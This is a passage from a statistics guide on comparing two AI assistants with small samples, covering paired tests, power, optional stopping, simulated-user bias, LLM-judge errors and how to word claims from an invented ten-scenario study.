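This doesn't contradict Bowyer and colleagues, who mention Newcombe's method but didn't test it or Bonett-Price. The advantage over their Bayesian method is small. Each setting had 300 simulated data sets, so a coverage figure near 90% can easily be off by two or three points by chance. The Bayesian method also detected real differences slightly more often (24.4% against 20.4%). The simulations had at least 15 items, so using Bonett-Price on ten scenarios goes a little beyond the evidence.

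Avoiding the poor methods matters much more than choosing between these better ones. On the invented data, the textbook interval for paired differences is 8 to 72 points and the percentile bootstrap interval is 10 to 70. Both exclude zero, although four splits are too few for significance on the exact or mid-p test. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, prints a bootstrap interval next to its significance tests, so a user with results like A's and B's could see p = 0.125 beside an interval that appears to show B is better. Arawjo chose mid-p for evalstats partly to avoid such conflicts, because mid-p seldom disagrees with the Bonett-Price interval about significance.

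### Final scores and turns

The protocol's primary measure, B's final score minus A's, averages 0 over the ten scenarios, with a standard error of 0.30 and a t interval of −0.67 to 0.67.

Pairing narrows the interval a lot here. If A's and B's scores had come from different scenarios, the interval would have been about −1.6 to 1.6. Most of the variation in each assistant's scores comes from some scenarios being harder than others, and subtracting one assistant's score from the other's within each scenario removes it. Pairing could widen the interval only if one assistant tended to do well where the other did badly.

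The t interval also tends to be more reliable for paired differences than for one assistant's mean. The differences between two lopsided sets of scores are often more symmetrical than the scores themselves. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 scores on a continuous scale, the interval's coverage was 87.9% for a single mean and 94.9% for a paired difference.

A test of the mean difference gives p = 1, the highest possible value. Greenland and colleagues warn that even a p-value of 1 can't establish that there is no difference, because many other values fit the data nearly as well. To claim that A and B are equivalent, a tester would have to state beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter. The whole interval falls within a limit of one point, but not within a limit of half a point.

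The restricted mean number of turns is 5.8 for A and 5.0 for B. B saved three turns in scenario 5, two each in scenarios 6 and 7, and one in scenario 8. The other six differences are zero. The average saving is 0.8 turns, with a t interval of −0.01 to 1.61, which just includes zero (p = 0.053).

Other methods give different answers for these ten numbers. A sign test counts only which assistant was faster. B was faster in all four scenarios where the two differed, so p = 0.125. A sign-flip test also uses the size of each saving. Like the permutation test for thresholds, it swaps the two assistants' results within scenarios, and *evalci* tries every combination of swaps for up to 12 items. Of the sixteen combinations for the four scenarios that differ, only two give an average difference as far from zero as the observed one, so p is again 0.125. A percentile bootstrap interval starts at 0.2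 turns, so it excludes zero.

The two exact tests are the most trustworthy because six zeros and four positive values are far from normally distributed. The tester can still report the saving of 0.8 turns and its t interval, but no conclusion should depend on whether the interval's lower end is −0.01 or 0.01. The saving also adds no evidence for B beyond its lead in successes, since both come from the same four scenarios.

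### How many conversations a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Testers often aim for 80%. For success rates p₁ and p₂ in two separate groups, with p̄ as their average, the number of conversations per assistant is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

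The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 is for 80% power.

| True success rates | Conversations per assistant |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Halving the difference between two assistants roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. Fisher's exact test requires a few more because it is stricter. Ten conversations per assistant are too few to detect even a gap as large as the one between A and B.

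When two assistants are compared on success in the same scenarios, the power to detect a difference depends on how often the scenarios split them, with one succeeding and the other failing, and on which one succeeds. Suppose B succeeds where A fails in 40% of such scenarios, and the reverse never happens. Ten scenarios would then produce the six splits needed for significance under the exact test only 17% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 19 scenarios with the exact test and 16 with mid-p. If A also wins some splits, the study needs more scenarios.

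Testers can also work backward from a fixed study size to the smallest difference it can reliably detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) does this for its own comparisons of AI agents, which used 60 tasks per benchmark. The exact test requires at least six changes, all in the same direction, for a significant result. In 60 tasks, that is a gain of 10 percentage points, so no smaller observed gain could be significant. A change that truly improved 5% of tasks would have produced a significant result 7.9% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would have taken 157 tasks.

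Graded scores can need far fewer conversations. With the spreads in the invented data, detecting a true difference of one point in final score would take about 45 conversations per assistant if the assistants ran on separate scenarios, but only about ten scenarios if both ran on the same ones. Ten is probably too few. In the earlier example, A's score had a variance of 1.2 across repeated runs of the same scenario. If B's varied as much, the paired differences should have a variance of at least 2.4, but the ten observed differences have a variance of 0.9. A variance of 2.4 would require about 21 scenarios. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small pilot can understate the variance and make an inadequate design look adequate.

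The same work cites an example from Miller in which collecting more responses per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeated runs often help more in a paired comparison than in measuring one assistant alone. Subtracting one assistant's results from the other's removes the variation in difficulty they share, so chance variation between runs makes up more of what remains.

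### When a small study does find a difference

A significant result from a small study is likely to exaggerate the difference, because only a large estimate can be significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating how much a significant result would exaggerate the difference and how often it would have the wrong sign.

Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 70%, and a tester runs ten separate conversations with each assistant. The standard error of the difference is about 21 points, so an estimated difference must be at least 42 points, four times the true difference, to be significant. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 8% of such studies would find a significant result. On average those results would be five times too large, and one in ten would favor the worse assistant.

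Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction become a problem when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, statistically significant estimates are only 12% too large on average.

Their main example shows that a sample of thousands can still be too small. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Research on births suggests that such differences are mostly around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from that study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time, and its size would be about eight times the true difference on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, the figures would be about 40% and 25 times.

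The true difference assumed in these calculations must come from outside the study. Greenland and colleagues object to calculating power from a study's own results, because this only restates the p-value. Gelman and Carlin agree and use earlier research instead. A team comparing A and B could look at previous updates to its assistant. If none of them changed the success rate by more than ten points, B's 40-point lead is probably mostly luck, and the same would be true if B had won two more scenarios, giving p = 0.031.

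### Several assistants or several measures

Comparing every pair of five assistants takes ten tests, which raises the chance of a false positive, as trying several thresholds does. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. When the tests share assistants and scenarios, the chance is still well above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In a small study this can make significance almost impossible. With ten tests, each p-value has to be at most 0.005. In a study of ten scenarios, McNemar's exact test reaches that only if one assistant succeeds in at least nine where the other fails.

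Holm's method gives the same protection and is less strict. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For comparisons between all pairs in a small sample, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's version, which also takes into account which differences can logically occur together. With three assistants, once a test has shown that A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. At most one of the two remaining comparisons can then be a false alarm, so the tester can compare each with the full 0.05. For intervals, Arawjo recommends widening each by Šidák's method, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's.

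Srinivasan and Menzies show that many leaderboards can do little to distinguish the systems they rank. They made 5,371 paired comparisons between runs of AI agents on seven benchmarks. Their correction for multiple comparisons was milder than Holm's because it only limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of runs with no significant difference |
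|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Mini | 48 | 40% |
| TAU Airline | 50 | 80% |
| SciCode | 65 | 100% |
| USACO | 307 | 22% |

On the 48 software tasks, the leading run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than a run that cost $34.16, but the difference wasn't significant. Srinivasan and Menzies stress that this result doesn't show the two agents are equally good. A buyer may still reasonably choose the cheaper agent by weighing cost and risk, without proof that the agents differ.

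Testing several measures causes the same problem as comparing several assistants. The invented study's protocol names the final score as its primary measure, so the test of that score needs no correction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* is a good model for a study with more tests. It compared results on the same 18 to 20 items with exact McNemar tests and Newcombe intervals, marked which of its 40 tests were planned before data collection, and gave Holm corrections across all 40 tests and separately across the 28 planned ones.

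### Adding conversations until a result appears

After ten scenarios, B leads by four splits to none and the mid-p value is 0.0625. If the tester adds scenarios until one more splits the assistants, and B wins it, the mid-p value drops to 0.031 and the result becomes significant. But if A and B are equally good, B has a 50% chance of winning that split, so that split alone has a 50% chance of producing a false positive in a test with a stated false-positive rate of 5%. If A wins the split, the tester can keep adding scenarios in the hope that B pulls ahead again.

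Repeatedly checking for significance as data come in raises the false positive rate, even if nobody intends to cheat. For normally distributed data, checking for p < 0.05 at two equally spaced points gives false positives 8% of the time. Five checks give 14% and ten give 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

Sequential designs let the tester look at the results early by using a stricter significance cutoff at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials in which the tester fixes the number of looks in advance and uses the same cutoff at each. With five looks, p has to be below about 0.016. The tester can stop when the difference is significant, when a useful difference has become unlikely, or when the interval is narrow enough. The method relies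 on a bell-curve approximation, and the paper's experiments started with 600 examples, so it doesn't transfer directly to ten conversations.

A small paired study can use a simpler design that needs no approximation:

1. Before the first conversation, write twenty scenarios and put them in random order.
2. Run both assistants on the first ten. Stop and report a difference if the exact McNemar p-value is at most 0.025.
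3. Otherwise, run the other ten and test all twenty together, again at 0.025.

Each look has at most a 2.5% chance of producing a false positive, so the total chance can't exceed 5%. The comparison of A and B would continue after the first look, because the p-value of 0.125 is above 0.025. If the next ten scenarios also split four to none, the final p-value would be 0.008. However, a final p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 no longer counts as significant.

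Some newer tests let the tester check the results after every conversation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one for comparing two ways of controlling a robot, where each trial takes human effort and a study may have only 10 or 50 trials. Evaluations that use conversations with real users face similar limits. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) controls false positives across many models at once, however often the tester checks. But it gathers evidence by rerunning a fixed benchmark, so its conclusions apply only to the questions in that benchmark. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that how much these methods reduce the sample needed depends on how difficult the comparison is, so two nearly equal assistants will usually still need the full sample.

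Bayesians don't consider looking early a problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the tester stopped. That is correct if the prior is reasonable, but it doesn't limit false positives to 5%. A tester who stops as soon as B is "95% likely" to be better will too often declare B better when the assistants are equal. The paper's own rule is safer because the tester stops when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which assistant is ahead.

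A team that has seen its ten results and had not planned a second look can base its test on new scenarios alone, as can a team that chose its threshold late. Pooling the new scenarios with the first ten would narrow the interval, but the pooled p-value would be too low because the team continued in response to B's early lead.

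## Errors from simulated users and automated judges

Running more conversations doesn't reduce bias, which is error in the same direction each time the study is repeated. If assistant B would succeed with 65% of real users and 80% of simulated ones, more simulated conversations only bring its measured success rate closer to 80%.

A bias that affects both assistants equally mostly cancels in the difference between their results, so it distorts a comparison less than a bias that favors one of them. A simulated user that volunteers every detail helps an assistant that fails to ask questions, and a judge that scores long answers higher helps the wordier assistant. Running both assistants on the same scenarios doesn't remove either effect.

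### People and simulators on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 measured this bias by replacing simulated users with people on τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer-service agents that can look up and change records. Each task gives the user a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a program determines success mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

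The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. These simulators were more cooperative than people and gave information earlier. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people sometimes complained, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

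However, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that explanation. Two simulators trained on real users' messages had conveyed only 68% and 80% of the user's requirements by the end of a conversation. An assistant can't meet a requirement that the simulator never mentioned, so the simulator causes some of the assistant's failures.

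Better instructions may not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The study also has limits, because its participants were acting out someone else's problem and often disagreed with the program's verdicts. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. The figures of 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the database was correct, and the gap in customer satisfaction could be different.

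Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, began by changing only the model that played the user. GPT-4o was the agent on all 115 retail tasks, with three runs for each user model:

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Two teams testing the same agent could therefore report results almost nine points apart because they chose different simulators.

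The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had sorted tasks into six difficulty levels by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, and took three from each level. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, against 50.0% in simulation. The gap was larger at some difficulty levels, and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where no simulated run had succeeded, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On moderately difficult tasks, with 60% success in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

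Some of the understatement on hard tasks may come from sorting tasks by their results in only five simulated runs. A task that succeeds in 20% of simulated runs has a 33% chance of failing all five, so new simulated runs would probably have produced a few successes at the "0%" level too. Sorting can't easily explain the overstatement at the 60% level, because new runs should drift up toward the 67.8% average for all retail tasks. But each level contained only three tasks, so the pattern by difficulty is much less certain than the finding that simulator choice matters.

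No single correction would fit every group of users either. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Success rates for participants aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries were between 43.5% and 46.2%.

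Simulation also changed the apparent causes of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of the failures with people. In most of the failures with people, the user had misunderstood or left something out. A team that studies only simulated failures may not learn how its assistant handles confused customers.

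### Early disclosure and turns to success

A simulator that reveals information early should make success come sooner. Suppose an assistant can complete a booking as soon as it has six required details. One assistant asks for one missing detail per turn, and another asks for all the missing details at once.

| Details in the user's first message | Asks one at a time | Asks for all at once |
|---|---|---|
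| 2 of 6 | success at turn 5 | success at turn 2 |
| 5 of 6 | success at turn 2 | success at turn 2 |

Early disclosure shortens the slower assistant's conversation by three turns and removes the difference between the two assistants. It can also turn a failure into a success if the real conversation would have reached the turn cap.

This is an inference, because neither τ-bench study measured turns to first success. Zhou and colleagues describe one return request that took a simulated customer 3 turns and a person 8, but they chose it as an illustration. Seshadri and colleagues counted total turns and found slightly more with simulated users (16.2) than with US participants (about 15). This is weak evidence against the inference, because a polite simulator may keep talking after the task is done, and the study scripted everyone's opening line.

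The premise has better support than the conclusion. Gul and colleagues tracked which parts of a request users had revealed by each turn of ordinary chatbot conversations. Real users had revealed 56% of those parts after their first message, while general-purpose models playing users had revealed 70% to 77%.

Studies disagree on whether simulated users take more or fewer turns than people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared the two groups on planning trips, meals, gifts and courses. Simulated users took fewer turns on average (3.82 against 4.44) but wrote messages almost five times as long. The gap in turns was widest for learning a new skill (2.81 against 4.11) and nearly absent for travel. However, the two groups didn't always talk to the same assistants. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports the opposite for a customer-service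 system in commercial use. Real conversations, which customers could leave at any time with or without an answer, had a median of three user turns. Simulated ones had a median of six, and a quarter of them stopped at a cap of eight.

A tester can't estimate how many turns a human would need by multiplying the number of simulated turns by a fixed factor. But the tester can specify in the scenario instructions which details the first message may contain, and check how often the simulator followed those instructions.

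### One wrong score is enough

Turns to success is especially sensitive to judge errors, because the first passing score settles the result. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unsuccessful turn 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, a conversation that never succeeds will still be marked successful within eight turns with probability

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A rule that uses only the score after the last turn gives the judge one chance to make this mistake, so the probability stays at 5%. The any-turn rule is better at handling the opposite error. If the judge wrongly fails a real success, a later turn can still pass, so the success is recorded late rather than lost, as it would be under last-turn scoring.

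If the invented table were the truth and such a judge scored the conversations, the expected results would be:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 4 | 8 |
| Expected successes as judged | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| True restricted mean turns | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Expected restricted mean turns as judged | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The judge has the same error rates for both assistants, but A gains more because it has more failures that can be wrongly scored as successes. This reduces B's lead from four successes to fewer than three.

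A judge's errors on successive turns are probably correlated, since it rereads most of the same transcript each time. If it misunderstands the task, it may do so at every turn. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a formula for correlated errors to explain why adding judges to a majority vote helps less than expected. The same formula, applied to turns, lowers the 34% to 21% if the correlation is 0.2, and to 13% if it is 0.5.

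Late successes deserve the most suspicion. If 20% of the conversations still running truly succeed at an early turn, and the judge passes all of those plus 5% of the rest, 17% of that turn's passes are false. If only 5% truly succeed at a later turn, 49% are false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming, when a model retries until its code passes the tests. The easy problems are solved in a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain yield more faulty programs that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the effect in mathematics too, and adds that rechecking the answers with language models underestimated how many were wrong.

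All four successes that put B ahead of A came late, at turns 5 to 7. In scenario 8, the score immediately fell back to 5 after the success, which is consistent with an isolated false pass.

One remedy is to require two passing scores in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false success within eight turns from 34% to 1.7%. The rule helps less if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The protocol must also specify which of the two turns counts as the turn of success.

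It is also better to have a program find the first passing turn than to ask the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that when counting the turns an assistant needed to recover from an error, people gave much higher counts than automated judges, whose averages were often below one. This is probably because a judge reading the whole conversation detects the fix but fails to identify where the trouble began. In the retail tasks, the result depended on which person supplied the reference count, so the evidence comes mostly from the telecom tasks.

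### What agreement with people does and doesn't show

Testers usually check a judge by having people grade some of the same conversations and then reporting Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zhou and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to check whether their participants had played their parts properly, and one of the researchers graded 51 of the same conversations:

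| | Researcher: fail | Researcher: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 9 | 6 |
| Judge: pass | 2 | 34 |

They agreed on 43 of 51 conversations, or 84%. Since both passed most of them, they would have agreed on 62% by chance, so κ is 0.59. By a common convention, values above 0.6 are "substantial" agreement and values above 0.8 are "almost perfect".

The single figure mixes two kinds of error. For turns to success, the important one is the false-pass rate. The judge passed 2 of the 11 conversations that the researcher failed, or 18%, with a Wilson interval of 5% to 48%. A validation set of mostly good conversations reveals little about how a judge treats bad ones, and some judges treat them very leniently. *Beyond Consensus (2025)* tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognized over 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback.

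High agreement also does not prevent false positives in comparisons between systems. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good but the judge was biased, and ran ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement lowered the false-positive rate, but the rate could still be about 37% with a κ of 0.81.

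A precise judge can be more likely than a noisy one to show a significant bias. A plausible reason is that random errors widen the interval, which hides any bias. For example, a precise judge that gives wordy answers an extra fifth of a point will agree with people almost everywhere, but this small, consistent bias will show up as a significant difference.

Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, in which six language models rated 860 student essays on four topics. Their average ratings agreed with people's on a random sample (κ = 0.66). The models' ratings differed significantly by topic (p = 0.0002), but those of trained people, who had rated every essay, did not (p = 0.47). Even averaged over six models, the ratings were 0.15 points too high for one topic and 0.06 too low for another.

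### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. For one assistant's success rate, it works like this:

1. Draw a random subset of the conversations and have people grade it.
2. On that subset, subtract the people's success rate from the judge's. The result is the estimated bias.
3. Subtract the bias from the judge's success rate on the remaining conversations.
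4. Widen the interval to allow for having estimated the bias from only a few labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate, which in words is

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's errors)/m

Here p is the judge's success rate on the n unlabeled conversations, and m is the number of labeled ones. Suppose a tester runs 240 conversations and people grade a random 40. The judge passes 140 of the other 200, or 70%. Among the 40, it wrongly passes five and wrongly fails one, so it overstates the success rate by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected success rate of 60%.

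| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 200 conversations | 70% | 64% to 76% |
| Corrected | 60% | 47% to 73% |
| People alone, 40 conversations | 60% | 45% to 75% |

The judge's own interval is narrow and excludes the corrected estimate. Subtracting 10 points from both ends would also be a mistake, because the bias is uncertain. The corrected interval is only a little narrower than the one from 40 human labels, so the 200 extra judged conversations added little precision. Newer versions of the method, including the one in the evalstats package, also adjust the weight of the judge's scores according to how well they track human labels.

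Arawjo gives a way to estimate the benefit in advance. With ρ as the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, the labels are worth about

m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human labels, where N is the total number of conversations. For 30 labels, 300 conversations and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

The evalstats package doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per assistant, and Arawjo advises at least 30. Its main comparison function also requires at least 50 judged items. The invented study has ten conversations per assistant, too few for this correction.

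The method also assumes that the labeled conversations are a random sample. If people grade only the transcripts that looked odd, the judge's error rate on them won't match its rate on the rest, and the correction may be too large. For a paired comparison, people should grade both assistants' conversations on each sampled scenario. The testers must not have used the labeled conversations to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is.

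Another correction uses the judge's two error rates. If a judge passes 95% of real successes and 20% of failures, an assistant with a true success rate of 90% scores 87.5%, and one with a true rate of 20% scores 35%. The errors lower the high rate, raise the low one and shrink the gap from 70 points to 52.5. A tester who knows the error rates can reverse this calculation to estimate the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops such a correction and gives confidence intervals for it. The method can still work when the labeled conversations differ from the rest, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both.

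Neither method corrects for errors introduced by the simulated user. Human grades of simulated transcripts can reveal the judge's scoring errors, but they don't show what a real customer would have typed.

### Checks for a small study

Running the scenarios again with a second simulator, from a different developer, costs little. The protocol should name one simulator as primary so that the testers can't choose between the results afterward. With ten scenarios, a few verdicts will change by chance, so the testers should read the conversations whose verdicts changed. The transcripts might show, for example, that B succeeded with one simulator because the user mentioned a budget unprompted, and failed with the other because B never asked about it.

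Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that they are realistic, since both may be too helpful in the same way. A language model's rating of how realistic the simulated user seems is no better. Gholami and colleagues had a judge rate the users in their dialogues, and simulated users scored higher than those in the reference set (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the scoring guide favored longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the assistants still rank in the same order. For the invented study, even four or five scenarios with real people would show whether people hold back details that the simulator provides unprompted.

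People should also grade a random subset of conversations without seeing the assistant's name or the judge's score. Two graders are better than one, because their disagreements show how much of the judge's error comes from ambiguity in the scoring guide. The subset should include turns from before the first success, or the graders can't find false passes.

With only ten scenarios, the testers can read all twenty transcripts instead of a sample. One person can probably read the 160 turns in a day. For each conversation, the reader should note which details the user gave without being asked, whether the user left out a requirement, and whether the user had everything needed at the turn the judge marked as the first success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) separates mistakes visible within one turn from mistakes in what the system carries from turn to turn, such as an item that silently drops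 out of an order. A reader can catch the second kind by keeping a running list of what the user has asked for.

If the reader disagrees with the judge, the testers should report both sets of scores. In the invented study, the reader should start with B's conversations on scenarios 5 to 8. If two of the four first successes in those conversations turned out to be false, B's lead would fall from four successes to two.

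## Separating directional from definitive claims in the report

Whoever commissioned the invented study will ask whether B is better than A. The testers can give a definite answer, say which one the results tentatively favor, or say that the results don't show a direction. These answers need different amounts of evidence, and testers can more easily choose fairly between them if they write the requirements into the protocol before seeing any scores.

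### What each claim requires

A definitive claim presents an effect of a stated size as settled for a stated population of conversations. An example is "B succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than A on hotel bookings like these." Before making such a claim, testers should be able to answer yes to the first four of these questions, and preferably to the fifth:

1. Did they fix the success rule, the main measure and the analysis before seeing any scores?
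2. Does the interval exclude every difference too small to matter?
3. Do other reasonable measures, such as nearby thresholds, favor the same assistant?
4. Have people checked the judge's scores and compared the simulated user with real users?
5. Has a second run on new scenarios given a similar result?

The second requirement is stricter than a significance test. Suppose a team decides that a lead of less than 10 points wouldn't justify switching assistants. An interval of 3 to 35 points excludes zero, so the difference is significant, but the true lead could still be below 10. As with the success threshold, the team has to choose the 10-point minimum in advance.

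A directional claim means only that the data favor one result over another. Testers should report the size of the difference, its interval and what would overturn the claim. For example, they could write that B's lead in successes would disappear if people read the transcripts and rejected B's successes at turns 5 to 7, or if A won four more of the next ten scenarios than B.

The third verdict is that the data don't show a direction. It applies when the estimated difference is close to zero or when reasonable measures disagree about which assistant is ahead. Even with this verdict, the assistants may differ a lot.

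For the claim that B is better than A, the answers are:

| Question | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance? | Yes |
| Interval excludes differences too small to matter? | No: −0.67 to 0.67 points for the final score, −2 to 69 percentage points for success |
| Reasonable measures agree? | No: mean final scores tie, B has more successes at a threshold of 7, and A has more at 6, 8 and 9 |
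| Judge and simulated user checked? | Not yet |
| Repeated on new scenarios? | No |

The main measure is an exact tie, so the data don't show whether A or B is better overall. The testers can still make the narrower directional claim that B reached a score of 7 in more scenarios than A, as long as they also report the results at the other thresholds.

A somewhat larger study could support a stronger claim. If the testers had planned twenty scenarios, and B had succeeded in eight where A failed while A never succeeded where B failed, the Bonett-Price interval for B's lead would be 13 to 60 percentage points. That would rule out any lead below 10 points, though the other requirements would still apply.

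### The probability that B is better

Some testers prefer to report the probability of direction, which here is the probability that B's true success rate is higher than A's. This is the 96% that came up in the comparison of the two assistants, and it can be calculated exactly. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, A's rate has a Beta(5, 7) distribution after four successes in ten, and B's has a Beta(9, 3) distribution after eight. A's rate then behaves like the fifth smallest of 11 random numbers between 0 and 1, and B's like the ninth smallest of another 11. The calculation goes like this:

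1. Put all 22 numbers in order.
2. A's fifth number is below B's ninth exactly when at least five of the lowest 13 numbers are A's.
3. There are 497,420 equally likely sets of 13 numbers, and 20,020 of them contain four or fewer of A's.

The probability that B's rate is higher is therefore

1 − 20,020/497,420 = 310/323 ≈ 96.0%

The same calculation gives very different answers for other success rules:

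| Success rule | A | B | Probability that B's rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7 or more at any turn | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 96% |
| Final score of 6 or more | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 32% |
| Final score of 7 or more | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 90% |
| Final score of 8 or more | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 33% |
| Final score of 9 or more | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11% |

For the mean final score, a flat prior gives each assistant a 50% probability of being better, because the estimated difference is zero. Reporting only the 96% would mislead readers about the assistants, because that figure is accurate for only one success rule.

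The figure also doesn't measure the size of B's lead, since a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of 40 points. The probability that B's rate is more than 10 points higher is about 89%.

A 96% probability of direction is weaker evidence than it sounds, even for a claim about direction alone. With a flat prior and normally distributed estimates, the probability of direction for whichever assistant is ahead equals 1 − p/2, where p is the two-sided p-value, so 96% corresponds to p = 0.08. If two assistants were equally good, one or the other would reach 96% in about 8% of studies.

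The prior can greatly change the probability that B is better. B won all four scenarios that split the assistants. If every possible share of splits won by B is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that B is better is 31/32, or 97%. If the team's earlier comparisons of similar versions had produced 18 splits, nine in each direction, adding those to the prior would lower the probability to 80%. A directional claim can include this probability, but the testers should also state the prior and give the interval.

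### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

The exact McNemar test on successes gives p = 0.125, so it doesn't rule out a difference of zero. This doesn't show that A and B succeeded equally often, because the estimated difference is 40 points and the interval includes leads for B of up to 69.

A small study will usually fail to rule out a difference of zero, even when the difference is real and useful. Suppose B succeeds where A fails in 30% of similar scenarios, and A succeeds where B fails in 10%. B would then help one more user in five, but a study of ten scenarios would find a significant difference only about 3% of the time with the exact test and 8% with the mid-p version.

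Assistants A and B tied at 6.6 on final score, but the invented protocol set no margin for calling them equal. The report can therefore say "the final scores don't show a direction." Saying "A and B are equally good" would also be an overclaim.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

In confirmatory research, researchers write down a hypothesis and plan the analysis before testing it. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses for later studies. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as ends of a continuum and considers both essential. Exploration should be good at finding what might work, and confirmation at filtering out false positives. When researchers present exploratory results as confirmatory, even unintentionally, readers trust those results too much.

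Testers can't use the same conversations to both find a pattern and confirm it. *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to claim that an effect was both discovered and confirmed in one experiment. Suppose the testers notice that B's extra successes all came after turn 4 and conclude that B is better at long conversations. They got this idea from the twenty transcripts, so they can't test it on the same transcripts.

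Rerunning the same ten scenarios wouldn't be enough either. Lange and colleagues warn that repeating exploratory work with a new seed or slightly different settings isn't confirmation. A confirmatory study needs a precise hypothesis, such as "B has a higher success rate than A between turns 5 and 8," and a design that can refute it, which includes having enough new scenarios.

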